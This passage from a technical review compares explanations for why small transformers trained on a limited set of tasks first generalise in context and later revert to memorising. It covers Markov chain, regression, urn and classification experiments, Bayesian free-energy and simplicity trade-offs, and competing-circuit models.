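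Here $q_i$ is the share of training sequences that come from chain $i$, and $L_i$ measures how well chain $i$ fits the prompt. The pair version multiplies the probabilities that chain $i$ gives to each step of the prompt, $L_i=\prod_j P_i(x_{j-1},x_j)$. This is the exact memorising predictor, the counterpart of dMMSE. The single-symbol version multiplies the long-run frequencies that the prompt's symbols have in chain $i$, so it does not depend on their order.

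Before comparing a model with the formulas, Park and colleagues ran two tests to find out which algorithm it resembles. They shuffled the prompt, which harms only a model that uses pairs. They also gave the model sequences from new chains and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of fresh random tables, as they should be if the model is memorising.

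The models memorised when trained on few chains and learned to count pairs when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they learned to generalise and then reverted to memorising. In the run with 128 chains, the errors on training chains and new chains both dropped sharply at around step 600, and then only the error on new chains began to rise. The model had therefore learned to generalise within the first 1% of the run's roughly 108,000 steps. With 64 chains, the model began to revert after about step 1,000.

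Park and colleagues then tried to express each model's predictions as a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions, choosing the weights to fit the model on *training* chains. The fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, the weight moved from counting single symbols to counting pairs, and from there to memorising with pairs, while the training loss changed smoothly throughout. The same weights then predicted how the model's error on new chains would fall and rise, although no new chain had gone into the fit. That is good evidence that the later errors come from a shift towards memorising and not from some general deterioration of the model. It concerns only the model's outputs, though, and not how the network arrives at them. (Park and colleagues have some internal evidence as well: they could reconstruct training tables from the network's neurons after the reversion but not while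 it was generalising.)

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced the four stages with their own two-layer transformer and described two boundaries in the number of chains $T$. Below the lower boundary, a model never learns to generalise from pairs. Between the two, it generalises from pairs for a time and then memorises. Above the upper boundary, it keeps generalising, though the claim that it does so indefinitely is extrapolated from finite runs.

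In their experiments, models trained on few chains also begin by generalising, but only crudely, from the frequencies of single symbols. This suggests that a low $T$ cuts the generalising stage short before its better form appears, rather than removing the stage. The earliest stage is hard to label, however. Park and colleagues say in one passage that models trained on a middling number of chains start by memorising, and in another that they start by counting single symbols. Gibson and colleagues point out that when $T$ is large, both single-symbol predictors give every symbol nearly the same probability, so a barely trained model resembles both.

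### One measure for three tasks

These experiments use different models, measures and vocabulary, so it is hard to be sure they all show the same effect. Wurgaft and colleagues addressed this by training the same kind of transformer on three tasks, including linear regression, and scoring all three in the same way.

In the second, a sequence consists of balls drawn from an urn, and the model predicts the type of the next ball. The training tasks are $T$ urns with different proportions of the types. The generalising predictor counts the balls of each type so far, with a small correction for its prior, while the memorising predictor averages the proportions of the training urns, weighted by how well each urn fits the draws. The order of the draws doesn't help predict the next ball, so this task is simpler than the Markov chain task.

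The third is a classification task like the one with characters. It uses $T$ random vectors, each with a fixed label of 0 or 1. A prompt lists noisy copies of some of them with their labels, then repeats one of them without its label. The generalising predictor compares the query with the noisy copies in the prompt. The memorising predictor compares it with the $T$ original vectors, which should give it an advantage because they have no noise. In Omniglot, the different drawings of one character play a similar role to the noisy copies.

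For each task, Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance $d$ between the transformer's predictions $h$ and those of the generalising predictor $G$ and the memorising predictor $M$, and combined the distances into one score:

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the model matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. In all three tasks, models with an intermediate number of training tasks started near 0 and moved towards 1 during training. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model blends the two predictors or that it is equally far from both, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the distance to each predictor. These distances show that one predictor accounts for most of the model's behaviour except near the boundary, where the model is switching between them.

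A fourth task comes from an appendix to *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025), which mainly studies the learning procedure that attention carries out inside a prompt. Each task is a set of five random directions in three-dimensional space, and every point on a sphere belongs to the class of the nearest direction. The prompt contains 30 labelled points and a query point, but not the directions. In the main experiments every prompt has new directions, so there is nothing to memorise. The appendix experiment limits training to $T$ fixed sets of directions and adds a layer in which the model can store them.

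With two sets, the model memorised at once. With 4, 8 or 16, its accuracy on new sets rose and then slowly faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it held up much better. In the run with 16 sets, accuracy on the training sets kept improving while accuracy on new sets fell, the same divergence as in regression. The model has only one attention layer, so its weights are fairly easy to interpret. When accuracy on new sets peaked, they resembled weights the researchers had worked out by hand for a general method, in which each labelled point votes for its own class and nearer points count for more. This resemblance had disappeared by the end of training. The check was small but valuable, because Dragutinović and colleagues had designed the task for another purpose.

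The workshop paper *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning* (2024), which also uses Markov chains, proposes a general condition that the tasks have in common. A generalising solution will be temporary if another solution fits the training distribution better and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can reach it. The "window of generalization" in the paper's subtitle opens once there are enough training tasks and closes when training reaches the narrower solution.

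Most of the condition nearly restates what training does, and its substance is in the part about reachability. In regression with a million tasks, for instance, the models of Raventós and colleagues did not reach dMMSE. The workshop paper adds that the narrower solution may come later if it requires a more complex circuit, which would explain the order of events but leaves open how to measure that complexity.

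### A model that forgets its prior instead

Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, describes a result that seems to point the other way, in which a model ends up relying too much on its prompt. The task is again linear regression, but the weight vectors come from a normal distribution centred on a nonzero vector $\mu$, with variance $\tau^2$ in each of the $d$ dimensions. A model can therefore benefit from learning that tasks lie near $\mu$.

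Lee's model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that mathematicians can analyse, with only two adjustable numbers. If $w$ is the weight vector behind the examples in the prompt, the model's estimate is, up to scaling,

$$\hat w=\alpha\mu+\kappa w .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model uses its stored knowledge of $\mu$, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly it uses the prompt. Early in training, both grow in size. Later, $\kappa$ keeps growing while $\alpha$ shrinks back to zero. Lee calls the loss of $\alpha$ "prior forgetting" and the growing reliance on the prompt "in-context overfitting".

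With many noiseless examples in the prompt, the reason is visible in the training loss, which works out as

$$(1-\alpha-\kappa)^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+(1-\kappa)^2 d\tau^2 .$$

Raising either number reduces the first term, so both rise at the start. Only $\kappa$ reduces the second term, so $\kappa$ continues towards 1. The first term then stays small only if $\alpha$ returns to zero. Forgetting $\mu$ does no harm on such prompts, because the examples already determine $w$.

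The harm appears in a test where the examples come from one task and the query from another, with only $\mu$ in common. The second term of the loss then becomes $(1+\kappa^2)d\tau^2$, which grows with $\kappa$. A model of this form does best by ignoring the examples and answering with $\mu$, which gives a loss of $d\tau^2$. At the end of training, the model's loss is twice that. The test loss falls at first and then rises, and Lee found the same U-shape in an ordinary transformer.

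The curve looks like the one for reversion but measures something different. New-task loss is measured on prompts whose examples and query share one unfamiliar task, so a model that relies on its prompt does well, whereas Lee's test uses prompts with misleading examples.

The two-number model also could not revert if it were trained on a short list of tasks, because no setting of $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ produces the memorising predictor. It can store only one vector, not $T$, and its estimate changes in proportion to $w$, whereas dMMSE jumps to the nearest training task. In the earlier example with training tasks at $-1$ and $+1$, the centre is zero, so the $\alpha$ term vanishes and the estimate is $\kappa w$. This estimate is twice as large for a new task at 0.8 as for one at 0.4, while dMMSE gives 1.0 for both after enough examples. The ordinary transformer that Lee trained could have stored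 a list of tasks, but its tasks came from a continuous distribution, so there was no list to store.

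## First explanation: a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training

Panwar and colleagues conjecture that models adopt ridge regression before dMMSE because it is simpler. The training tasks are a list of separate points, which "perhaps contains lots of unnecessary details", while the normal distribution they are drawn from is smooth and can be described by its centre and spread alone. A network that learns simple things more easily would learn the distribution before the list. Lists of two to eight tasks are simpler than the distribution, and models trained on them memorise without generalising first.

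Panwar and colleagues do not define or measure simplicity. They suggest that a list becomes less simple as it gets longer, but oddly rank lists of 4,096 or more tasks as simpler than lists of 16 to 2,048, perhaps because a very long list resembles the normal distribution. That resemblance does not make the list easier to memorise.

The conjecture holds only if the preference for simplicity acts during training, not while the model reads a prompt. Another of their experiments suggests that trained models have no such preference of their own when they read a prompt. They trained transformers on sums of sine and cosine waves and worked out which frequencies the models' answers implied after only two examples. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the models did not favour low ones. When either low or high frequencies were more common, the models leaned towards the more common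 ones. Training, however, went less well on more complex data. With the mixture weighted towards high frequencies, the model learned slowly when there were five frequencies and failed to learn when there were ten.

The conjecture's main gap is that it does not explain why the simple solution later fades. Carroll and colleagues point out that explanations based only on accuracy account for the final memorising stage but not the generalising stage before it. They combine the two ideas by proposing that training trades accuracy against simplicity, and that accuracy counts for more as training goes on.

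### Why more data favours the more complex solution

Carroll and colleagues take this trade-off from Bayesian statistics, where it follows from a theorem. Instead of training a single network, a Bayesian would assign a probability to every possible setting of its weights and update those probabilities on $n$ samples of data. The probability of a region of settings would then depend on how well the settings in it fit the data and on how many of them fit well.

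For the region around a solution $u$, that probability is proportional to

$$Z=\int e^{-n\ell(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw ,$$

where $\ell(w)$ is the loss at the setting $w$ and $\varphi$ is the prior. The exponential shrinks quickly as the loss rises, so only settings whose loss is within roughly $1/n$ of the minimum contribute much. Suppose that the volume of settings within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. The settings that matter then fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and $Z$ is roughly $e^{-n\ell(u)}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is called the free energy:

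$$F(u)\approx n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\log n .$$

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The statistician Sumio Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula, with smaller correction terms, for a class of models that includes neural networks.

The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures the complexity of a solution. If a network had a single weight $w$ and its loss were $w^2$, the loss would stay below $\varepsilon$ for $w$ between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The width of that range is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. Ten such weights give $\lambda=5$, and adding 90 weights that have no effect on the loss leaves it at 5. The coefficient therefore depends on how many weights must be set precisely, not on how many the network has.

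The free energy multiplies loss by $n$ but complexity only by $\log n$, so complexity can outweigh loss when there are few samples, but loss eventually dominates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dMMSE has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression and a complexity coefficient 20 higher. After 1,000 samples, its better fit lowers its free energy by 10, but its complexity adds $20\times6.9=138$, so ridge regression has the lower free energy. After 100,000 samples, the better fit lowers it by 1,000 and the complexity adds only 230, so dMMSE has a much lower free energy. The two free energies are equal just below 20,000 samples.

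The same reasoning applies to different numbers of training tasks. With very few tasks, dMMSE should have both lower loss and lower complexity than ridge regression, so the model should learn it directly. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so the model moves towards ridge regression first and dMMSE later. With very many tasks, dMMSE is only slightly more accurate and has to store a long list of tasks, so the switch from ridge regression to dMMSE should come extremely late.

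### Measuring the complexity of trained models

Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating the coefficient for their own transformers. Starting from each model's trained weights, they ran eight random walks of 4,000 small steps, using a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step combined a move towards lower loss, some random noise and a weak pull back to the starting point. They discarded the first 2,500 steps of each walk and averaged the rise in loss over the rest. The estimate is this average multiplied by a constant that reflects the level of noise. If a solution needs few weights to be precise, the noise raises the loss only slightly, so the estimate is low.

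The coefficient depends on the network, so the formulas for ridge regression and dMMSE do not have one. Carroll and colleagues instead used fully trained models, with those trained on few tasks representing dMMSE and those trained on many representing ridge regression. Among the dMMSE-like models, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks. It exceeded the value for the ridge-like models at around the number of tasks where temporary generalisation first appears. The gap in loss between the two formulas shrank as the number of tasks increased. The explanation depends on both trends. Three smaller architectures gave similar results.

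This evidence supports the explanation, but it has gaps. The coefficient of the dMMSE-like models stopped rising above 32 tasks, although storing more tasks should take more weights. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these models only approximated dMMSE. With very many tasks, no model reached dMMSE, so they could not check the explanation's assumption that dMMSE is much more complex in that range. The random walks also settled least well for the final versions of models trained on few tasks, which are the stand-ins for dMMSE.

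They also estimated the coefficient throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate numbers of tasks, it jumped at about the time the new-task loss was lowest, as one would expect if the model were switching from a simple solution to a complex one. For larger intermediate numbers, the jump was faint or missing. The coefficient fell late in training in every run, which may have hidden the jump.

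### A formula for the mix of the two predictors

The free-energy argument gives the order in which solutions should appear, but not what a model will output at a given moment. Wurgaft and colleagues derive a formula for the outputs. They treat the network as a learner with two hypotheses, the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$, whose answer is a weighted average of the two:

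$$h=p\,M+(1-p)\,G .$$

The memorising weight $p$ is the probability that a Bayesian learner would assign to $M$ after the training so far. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds $\eta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ equal the learner's initial log-odds plus the evidence from the data. Each piece of training data adds $\Delta L=L_G-L_M$ to the evidence on average, where $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks. After $N$ steps, an ideal learner would have accumulated $N\Delta L$ of evidence.

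Wurgaft and colleagues make two assumptions about how networks differ from an ideal learner with no preferences. The first is that networks learn with diminishing returns. In many experiments, the gap between a network's loss and its final value shrinks as a power law, in proportion to $1/N^{\alpha}$ after $N$ training steps. They infer that $N$ steps give a network only as much evidence as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ steps would give an ideal learner, where $\gamma$ is a constant. If $\alpha=0.5$, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence. The derivation is loose. For instance, it treats $\gamma$ as one constant, although by their own definition it depends on the predictor's loss. It is safer to regard the power law as a guess about the shape of the curve that the data may or may not support.

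The other assumption is a bias towards simplicity. Before seeing any data, the learner gives a predictor with complexity $K$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$. Here $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the predictor. The exponent $\beta$ allows for the fact that a program twice as long need not be twice as hard for a transformer to implement. Putting the pieces together gives

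$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}} .$$

There is no general way to compute the length of the shortest program, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compression. They write each predictor in Python, remove the comments, add any data it needs, such as the table of training tasks, and compress the bundle with four standard programs. The smallest result is their estimate of $K$. Random numbers barely compress, so the memorising bundle grows with every training task, while the generalising one stays the same size.

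The exponent greatly reduces the penalty for complexity. A table of 64 training tasks in eight dimensions holds 512 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 32 bits each. Without the exponent, the prior odds against memorising would be around $2^{16{,}000}$ to one, and no realistic amount of training would overcome them. With $\beta=0.3$, for example, a predictor of 20,000 bits counts as about 20 bits and one of 4,000 bits as about 12.

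The table shows how the formula behaves over training for the invented values $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\Delta L=0.01$, with a complexity penalty of 10 for the whole second term. The last column applies the resulting weight to the earlier one-dimensional prompt with $x=1$ and $y=0.4$, for which dMMSE estimated 0.92 and ridge regression 0.32.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Log-odds | Memorising weight | Estimate |
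|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.32 |
| 250,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2,250,000 | 15 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.92 |

For the first quarter of a million steps, the model looks like pure ridge regression, although evidence for memorising is building up. The weight on the memorising solution then climbs from 0.007 to 0.993 as the number of steps grows ninefold. If every step counted in full ($\alpha=0$), the same climb would take only a threefold increase, so the power law makes the shift to memorising both later and more gradual. Adding training tasks lengthens the list to be memorised and usually narrows the gap in loss between the two solutions, and both changes delay the crossover.

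### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 configurations of their regression, classification and urn tasks, which differed in network width, prompt length and number of dimensions. For each configuration, they trained 11 transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and saved checkpoints during training. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' outputs on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest to check the fit.

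The formula matched the transformer's outputs very closely. In linear regression the mean $R^2$, the share of variation in those outputs that the formula accounts for, was 0.97. In classification the mean agreement was 0.92, and for the urns the mean rank correlation was 0.97. Leaving out any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted memorisation much too early, and without $\beta$ it penalised complexity too heavily.

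This is impressive because the formula has so little freedom. The two predictors determine the loss gap and the compression programs determine the complexities, which leaves only three adjustable numbers to produce the right mix at every checkpoint of all 11 runs. Park and colleagues instead fitted new weights for every checkpoint and every number of chains, which would take over 900 parameters on many of the grids here.

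An $R^2$ of 0.97 is easier to reach than it sounds, though, because the test prompts come from the training tasks. Once such a prompt contains plenty of examples, both predictors give nearly the right answer, so even the wrong mix of the two would score well. A better sign is that the predicted memorising weight correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the score that shows which predictor a transformer resembles. That score is computed from the same transformers' outputs, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the formula to it.

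The fit also doesn't show why the formula works. Other mechanisms could produce similar curves if they also made memorising slow to learn, and slower with a longer list. The trade-off explanation claims specifically that complexity sets the delay, so it depends heavily on how good its measure of complexity is. Turnbull and Simon stress that their rival explanation involves no curve-fitting to training runs.

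### Is a short program easy for a transformer?

Program length could be a poor measure of how complex either predictor is for a transformer. Ridge regression takes only a line or two of Python because a library function does the matrix algebra, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave the libraries out of the compressed bundle. A transformer has no such function and must build the calculation out of its own layers. The weights in dMMSE, however, have the same mathematical form as attention weights.

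In three of the classification configurations, the transformers memorised short lists of items readily, which suggests that storing a few items was easier for them than learning to copy labels from the prompt. The formula did not capture this difference because the compressed programs for the two predictors were about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected the fit by multiplying the size of the generalising program by five in those three configurations only. They disclose this and call the assumed link between program length and difficulty for a transformer a "crucial limitation". Still, by choosing the correction after seeing the mismatch, they largely concede the objection that this link may not hold.

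The natural reply is to measure complexity in the network itself, as the local learning coefficient does. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect this coefficient to compression. They prove that, for one way of encoding data with a network, the extra length needed to describe the network's solution grows as $\lambda\log n$, the same term as in the free energy. They also compressed Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. Models with higher estimated coefficients could generally be compressed less before their loss rose by a set amount.

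This supports the idea that complexity and compressibility go together, but Urdshals and colleagues compressed trained networks, not Python programs. The two measures also seem to give different results for regression. The compressed list of tasks grows with every added task, whereas Carroll and colleagues' coefficient levelled off above 32 tasks, in the middle of the range where models revert. If their models had only partly learned dMMSE, this difference may not matter, but nobody has shown that.

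### What the two-predictor assumption leaves out

At the very start of training, there is no evidence and only the complexity penalty remains, so the formula puts nearly all the weight on the generalising predictor. This wrongly implies that an untrained network already performs ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only once some mix of the two predictors comes close to the transformer's outputs. They chose the cut-off for closeness by rule of thumb.

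They reply that this early period is short, and that alternatives such as always predicting the average soon describe the model much less accurately than the two predictors do. That justifies the cut-off in practice, but it means the formula starts with a model that has already learned to generalise. It describes how the balance shifts from there but does not explain how a network learns ridge regression. The free-energy account has a similar weakness, because the correction terms it ignores matter most when $n$ is small.

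Two predictors are also too few for the Markov chain task of Park and colleagues. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the formula to be straightforward to extend to this task, but they have not done so. They also have not tested the formula's outputs on new tasks, where the reversion hurts performance. Park and colleagues' fitted weights did work on new chains, which is some reason to think the formula would work on new tasks too.

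The formula predicts that the memorising weight will eventually approach 1 whenever memorising has the lower loss, but some transformers trained at a constant learning rate levelled off below that. Lowering the learning rate over time brought some runs closer to the prediction, but not reliably. In linear regression, it worked when the learning rate was first warmed up over 500 steps, but failed when the warm-up took 5,000.

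### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

No theorem guarantees that training behaves as the Bayesian calculation predicts. Training moves a single setting of the weights step by step towards lower loss, whereas the calculation compares regions of settings by their volume, including regions that training never reaches.

Some evidence suggests that they are related. Panwar and colleagues cite work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that the solutions gradient descent reaches correlate strongly with Bayesian predictions for a range of networks. That result concerns the end of training, whereas the reversion happens during it. Carroll and colleagues cite a more relevant study, by Chen and colleagues, of small autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. Those networks switched between encoding schemes during training in a way that was consistent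 with Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues say only that training follows some principle resembling the Bayesian one, whose exact form is still unknown.

Wurgaft and colleagues defend the formula differently. Their method, rational analysis, comes from cognitive science, where researchers explain behaviour as the best response to a task under given constraints, without claiming that the brain carries out the calculation. On this view, the formula can accurately describe a transformer's behaviour even if nothing inside the transformer resembles Bayes' rule. This is a fair defence of the formula as a description, but it does not explain how the weights come to produce the trade-off. Wurgaft and colleagues leave that to studies of circuits and of gradient descent.

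The two processes differ in at least two cases. The free-energy formula implies that a model trained on any finite number of tasks should eventually revert, but Carroll and colleagues' models with 362 or more tasks never did within their runs. In grokking, the general solution is simpler at equal loss, so the two main terms of the free energy favour it from the start, yet memorising comes first. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller correction terms could also account for this order. To establish that explanation, someone would have to measure those terms and show that they favour memorising in grokking but not in regression.

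## Second explanation: competing circuits that learn at different speeds

The second explanation addresses how a network's weights produce the reversion, which the first leaves open. On this view, a network contains several circuits, each a set of components that carries out one identifiable computation. One circuit works out the task from the prompt, another retrieves what the network stored during training, and each improves at its own speed. The generalising circuit can form first because it uses the same computation for every task, whereas the memorising circuit has to store each task separately.

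### Copying and storing in a one-layer transformer

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) worked this out for a network small enough to describe with equations in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. The network has one attention layer followed by a feedforward block, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. Their task is like the classification task that Wurgaft and colleagues later used, but without noise. Each of the $T$ training items is a random 63-dimensional vector with a fixed label of $+1$ or $-1$. A prompt lists $k=100$ labelled items and then repeats one without its label. The network can copy the missing label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

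The network memorised the labels and did not learn to copy when the list had far fewer than about 10,000 items, but it learned to copy and memorised little when the list had far more. Nguyen and Reddy argue that the outcome in their network depends on whether it learns to copy before it has finished memorising, rather than on whether the list exceeds its capacity.

To show this, they built a simpler model that adds up two scores:

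$$z=\underbrace{\phi(x_q)}_{\text{memory}}+\underbrace{w\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,\ell_j}_{\text{copying}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\beta x_j^\top x_q}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}e^{\beta x_l^\top x_q}} .$$

A positive total favours the label $+1$ and a negative total favours $-1$. The feedforward block $\phi$ receives only the query $x_q$. Attention averages the labels $\ell_j$ in the prompt, with larger weights $a_j$ on items more similar to the query. $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights depend on similarity, and $w$ sets how much this average contributes to the total. Both $\beta$ and $w$ start near zero. At that point, attention spreads almost evenly over all 100 items, and their average label carries almost no information about the query.

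Early in training, the two numbers grow at roughly these rates:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{c}{k}\,e^{\beta},\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{c}{k}\,w\,e^{\beta},$$

where $c$ is the average probability that the feedforward block still gives to the wrong label. Copying develops slowly at first, because the matching item gets only $1/k$ of the attention. It then takes off abruptly, because growth in each number speeds up growth in the other. The factor $c$ links the two circuits even though they share no parts. It falls from one half towards zero as the block memorises, which leaves less and less error for copying to correct. If memorising finishes first, the network never learns to copy.

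Nguyen and Reddy measured memorisation speed separately by training feedforward blocks without attention on lists of 500 to 50,000 items. Their measure of the time to memorise a list of $T$ items grew as $T^{0.7}$, so doubling the list multiplied the time by about 1.6. The measure would be infinite for a block that could not store its whole list. It was finite throughout this range, so capacity did not set the threshold in their network.

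The time to learn copying should grow in proportion to $k$, and it did in the original transformer. The two times are equal when $T^{0.7}$ is proportional to $k$, so the threshold number of items should grow as $k^{1/0.7}$, or about $k^{1.43}$. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the transformer. The agreement is impressive because the 0.7 came from networks with no attention layer and no prompts.

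### How independent the two circuits are

The copying and memory circuits are independent in the simpler model, but they could interact in the transformer, where the feedforward block receives the attention layer's output along with the query. Nguyen and Reddy therefore tested six predictions of the model on the transformer, including the two about prompt length.

The most direct test of independence compares two losses. Suppose the network copies with strength $w$ and has memorised little. If the prompt contains the query item, the loss is about $e^{-w}$. If it does not, the network attends to an unrelated item and copies its label, which is wrong half the time. Each wrong label gives a loss of about $w$, so the average loss is $w/2$. For example, a loss of 0.01 on prompts with the query item means that $w$ is about 4.6, so the loss on prompts without it should be about 2.3. In runs where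 in-context learning appeared and later declined, the measured losses stayed close to this relation before the decline, and to the same relation with the two losses swapped afterwards.

The model also correctly predicts that runs differing only in their random starting weights will vary widely in when they learn to copy, because the time this takes depends exponentially on the starting value of $\beta$. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 such runs near the threshold, and most learned to copy either early or not at all. The trade-off explanation as it stands has trouble accounting for this variation, because the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives one mix of predictors for each number of tasks and training steps and has no term for the starting weights.

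The explanation also predicts that copying is harder to learn when the labels in each prompt are exactly balanced. With random labels, one label usually has a small majority, and the query is slightly more likely to have that label because it is one of the listed items. Using the average label therefore improves the network's predictions before it can match items, and learning to do this pushes $w$ in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every prompt, many more runs failed to learn copying. The speed at which a generalising circuit forms can thus depend on a chance imbalance that has little to do with what the circuit eventually computes.

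### Why copying fades in this model

The different speeds explain what the network learns first, but not why it would later stop copying. Once the network has learned to copy, the training loss is approximately $c_3e^{-w}$, where $c_3$ is a second measure of how much the feedforward block has yet to memorise, starting near 1 and shrinking towards zero. A larger $w$ always lowers this loss, so copying never fades. Memorising continues, but the small factor $e^{-w}$ makes it extremely slow.

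To obtain a decline, Nguyen and Reddy add weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to the attention layer. The loss becomes

$$c_3\,e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2 ,$$

which is lowest where $we^{w}=c_3/\lambda$. As memory takes over, copying brings less benefit, while the penalty stays the same. The table gives the resulting values of $w$ for $\lambda=0.001$, together with the probability that copying by itself would give to the right label.

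| Left to memorise ($c_3$) | Copying strength ($w$) | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 50% |

In the transformer too, in-context learning declined only when the attention layer had heavier weight decay than the feedforward block, which limits how far this explanation extends. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the query is an exact copy of an item in the prompt, so copying can be perfect and memorisation cannot improve on it. In regression, dMMSE has a lower training loss, which favours reverting to it even without weight decay. There is good evidence that the circuits learn at different speeds, but the cause of the decline seems to differ from task to task.

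### Two strategies that share a layer

In the 2025 character experiment by Singh and colleagues, the circuits are far from independent. Their small transformer has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feedforward blocks, so both strategies must run through attention. In-context learning gives way to context-constrained in-weights learning, a hybrid strategy in which the model uses memory to choose among the labels in the prompt.

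While in-context learning lasts, the network uses an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it:

- In layer 1, the position of each label attends to the image just before it and picks up information about that image.
- In layer 2, the query attends to the label whose attached image matches it, and copies that label to the output.

The hybrid differs in layer 1, where each label's position attends to itself and so carries information only about the label. In layer 2, the query attends to the label that training has associated with its character, and again copies it to the output. In both strategies, therefore, layer 2 matches the query against whatever information the label positions carry.

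Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different moments of the same training run. They replaced layer 2 in each saved version of the network with layer 2 from the end of training. For versions saved after the initial learning phase, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, including during the period of in-context learning. When they instead kept layer 1 from one moment and took layer 2 from later versions, the behaviour stayed as it was at that moment. The reversion in this network is therefore a change in what layer 1 does.

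Sharing a layer also helps in-context learning to form. Singh and colleagues trained the network on prompts with reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve, and it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it layer 2 from a network that had ended up with the hybrid, it learned quickly. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when memorising was also possible.

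However, that network had gone through a stage of in-context learning, and its layer 2 might have kept traces of it. For a stricter test, they trained another network on prompts that only the hybrid can solve. Its layer 2 still enabled in-context learning when they took it from a point between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier versions of the layer had not learned enough, and later ones had presumably become too specialised.

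The hybrid can also block in-context learning. Singh and colleagues switched networks from the hybrid-only prompts to the ordinary ones. Networks that had trained only briefly before the switch went through a period of in-context learning, but those that had fully formed the hybrid never did. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", after a term from game theory.

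They ruled out two simpler accounts. The first was that in-context learning is a necessary step towards the hybrid. When they blocked in-context learning by stopping layer 1 from attending to the preceding image, the hybrid developed much as before. The second was that in-context learning came from a lucky set of starting weights. They identified the three layer 1 heads that were responsible for it and retrained from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later than before.

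Some of the results depend on the architecture. In-context learning emerged in these two-layer networks only when they learned their own representation of position. When the networks had feedforward blocks and were trained on only five drawings of each character, in-context learning faded and then returned, so Singh and colleagues could not say how such models would eventually behave.

### A model with four vectors

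Singh and colleagues condensed their account into a small mathematical model. Let the vector $u$ stand for what layer 1 does in in-context learning, $v$ for what it does in the hybrid, and $r$ and $s$ for the parts of layer 2 that both strategies use. Stars mark the correct values. Gradient descent adjusts the four vectors to minimise

$$\big(\lVert u^*\!\otimes r^*\!\otimes s^*-u\otimes r\otimes s\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert v^*\!\otimes r^*\!\otimes s^*-v\otimes r\otimes s\rVert^2+\rho\,\lVert u\otimes v\rVert^2 .$$

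The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the others, so a strategy works only when all three of its vectors are right. The loss multiplies the two strategies' errors together, so it is small if either strategy succeeds. The constant $\mu$ leaves some loss if only in-context learning succeeds, which gives the hybrid a final advantage. The last term penalises having $u$ and $v$ at the same time, because they compete for layer 1.

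In the simulations, $u$ has 20 entries and $v$ has 160, which makes the hybrid slower to learn. In-context learning forms first, which also trains $r$ and $s$. When $v$ catches up, the competition term drives $u$ back to zero. With $\mu=0$, in-context learning persists.

Singh and colleagues built in the final outcome by choosing a positive $\mu$. The model therefore shows that a shared layer, different speeds and a small final advantage are enough to produce the rise and fall, but not where the advantage comes from. The hybrid also gets slightly worse for a while as in-context learning nears completion, which they did not design it to do. They then looked again at their transformer's loss curve and found the same bump.

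### Two circuits for Markov chains

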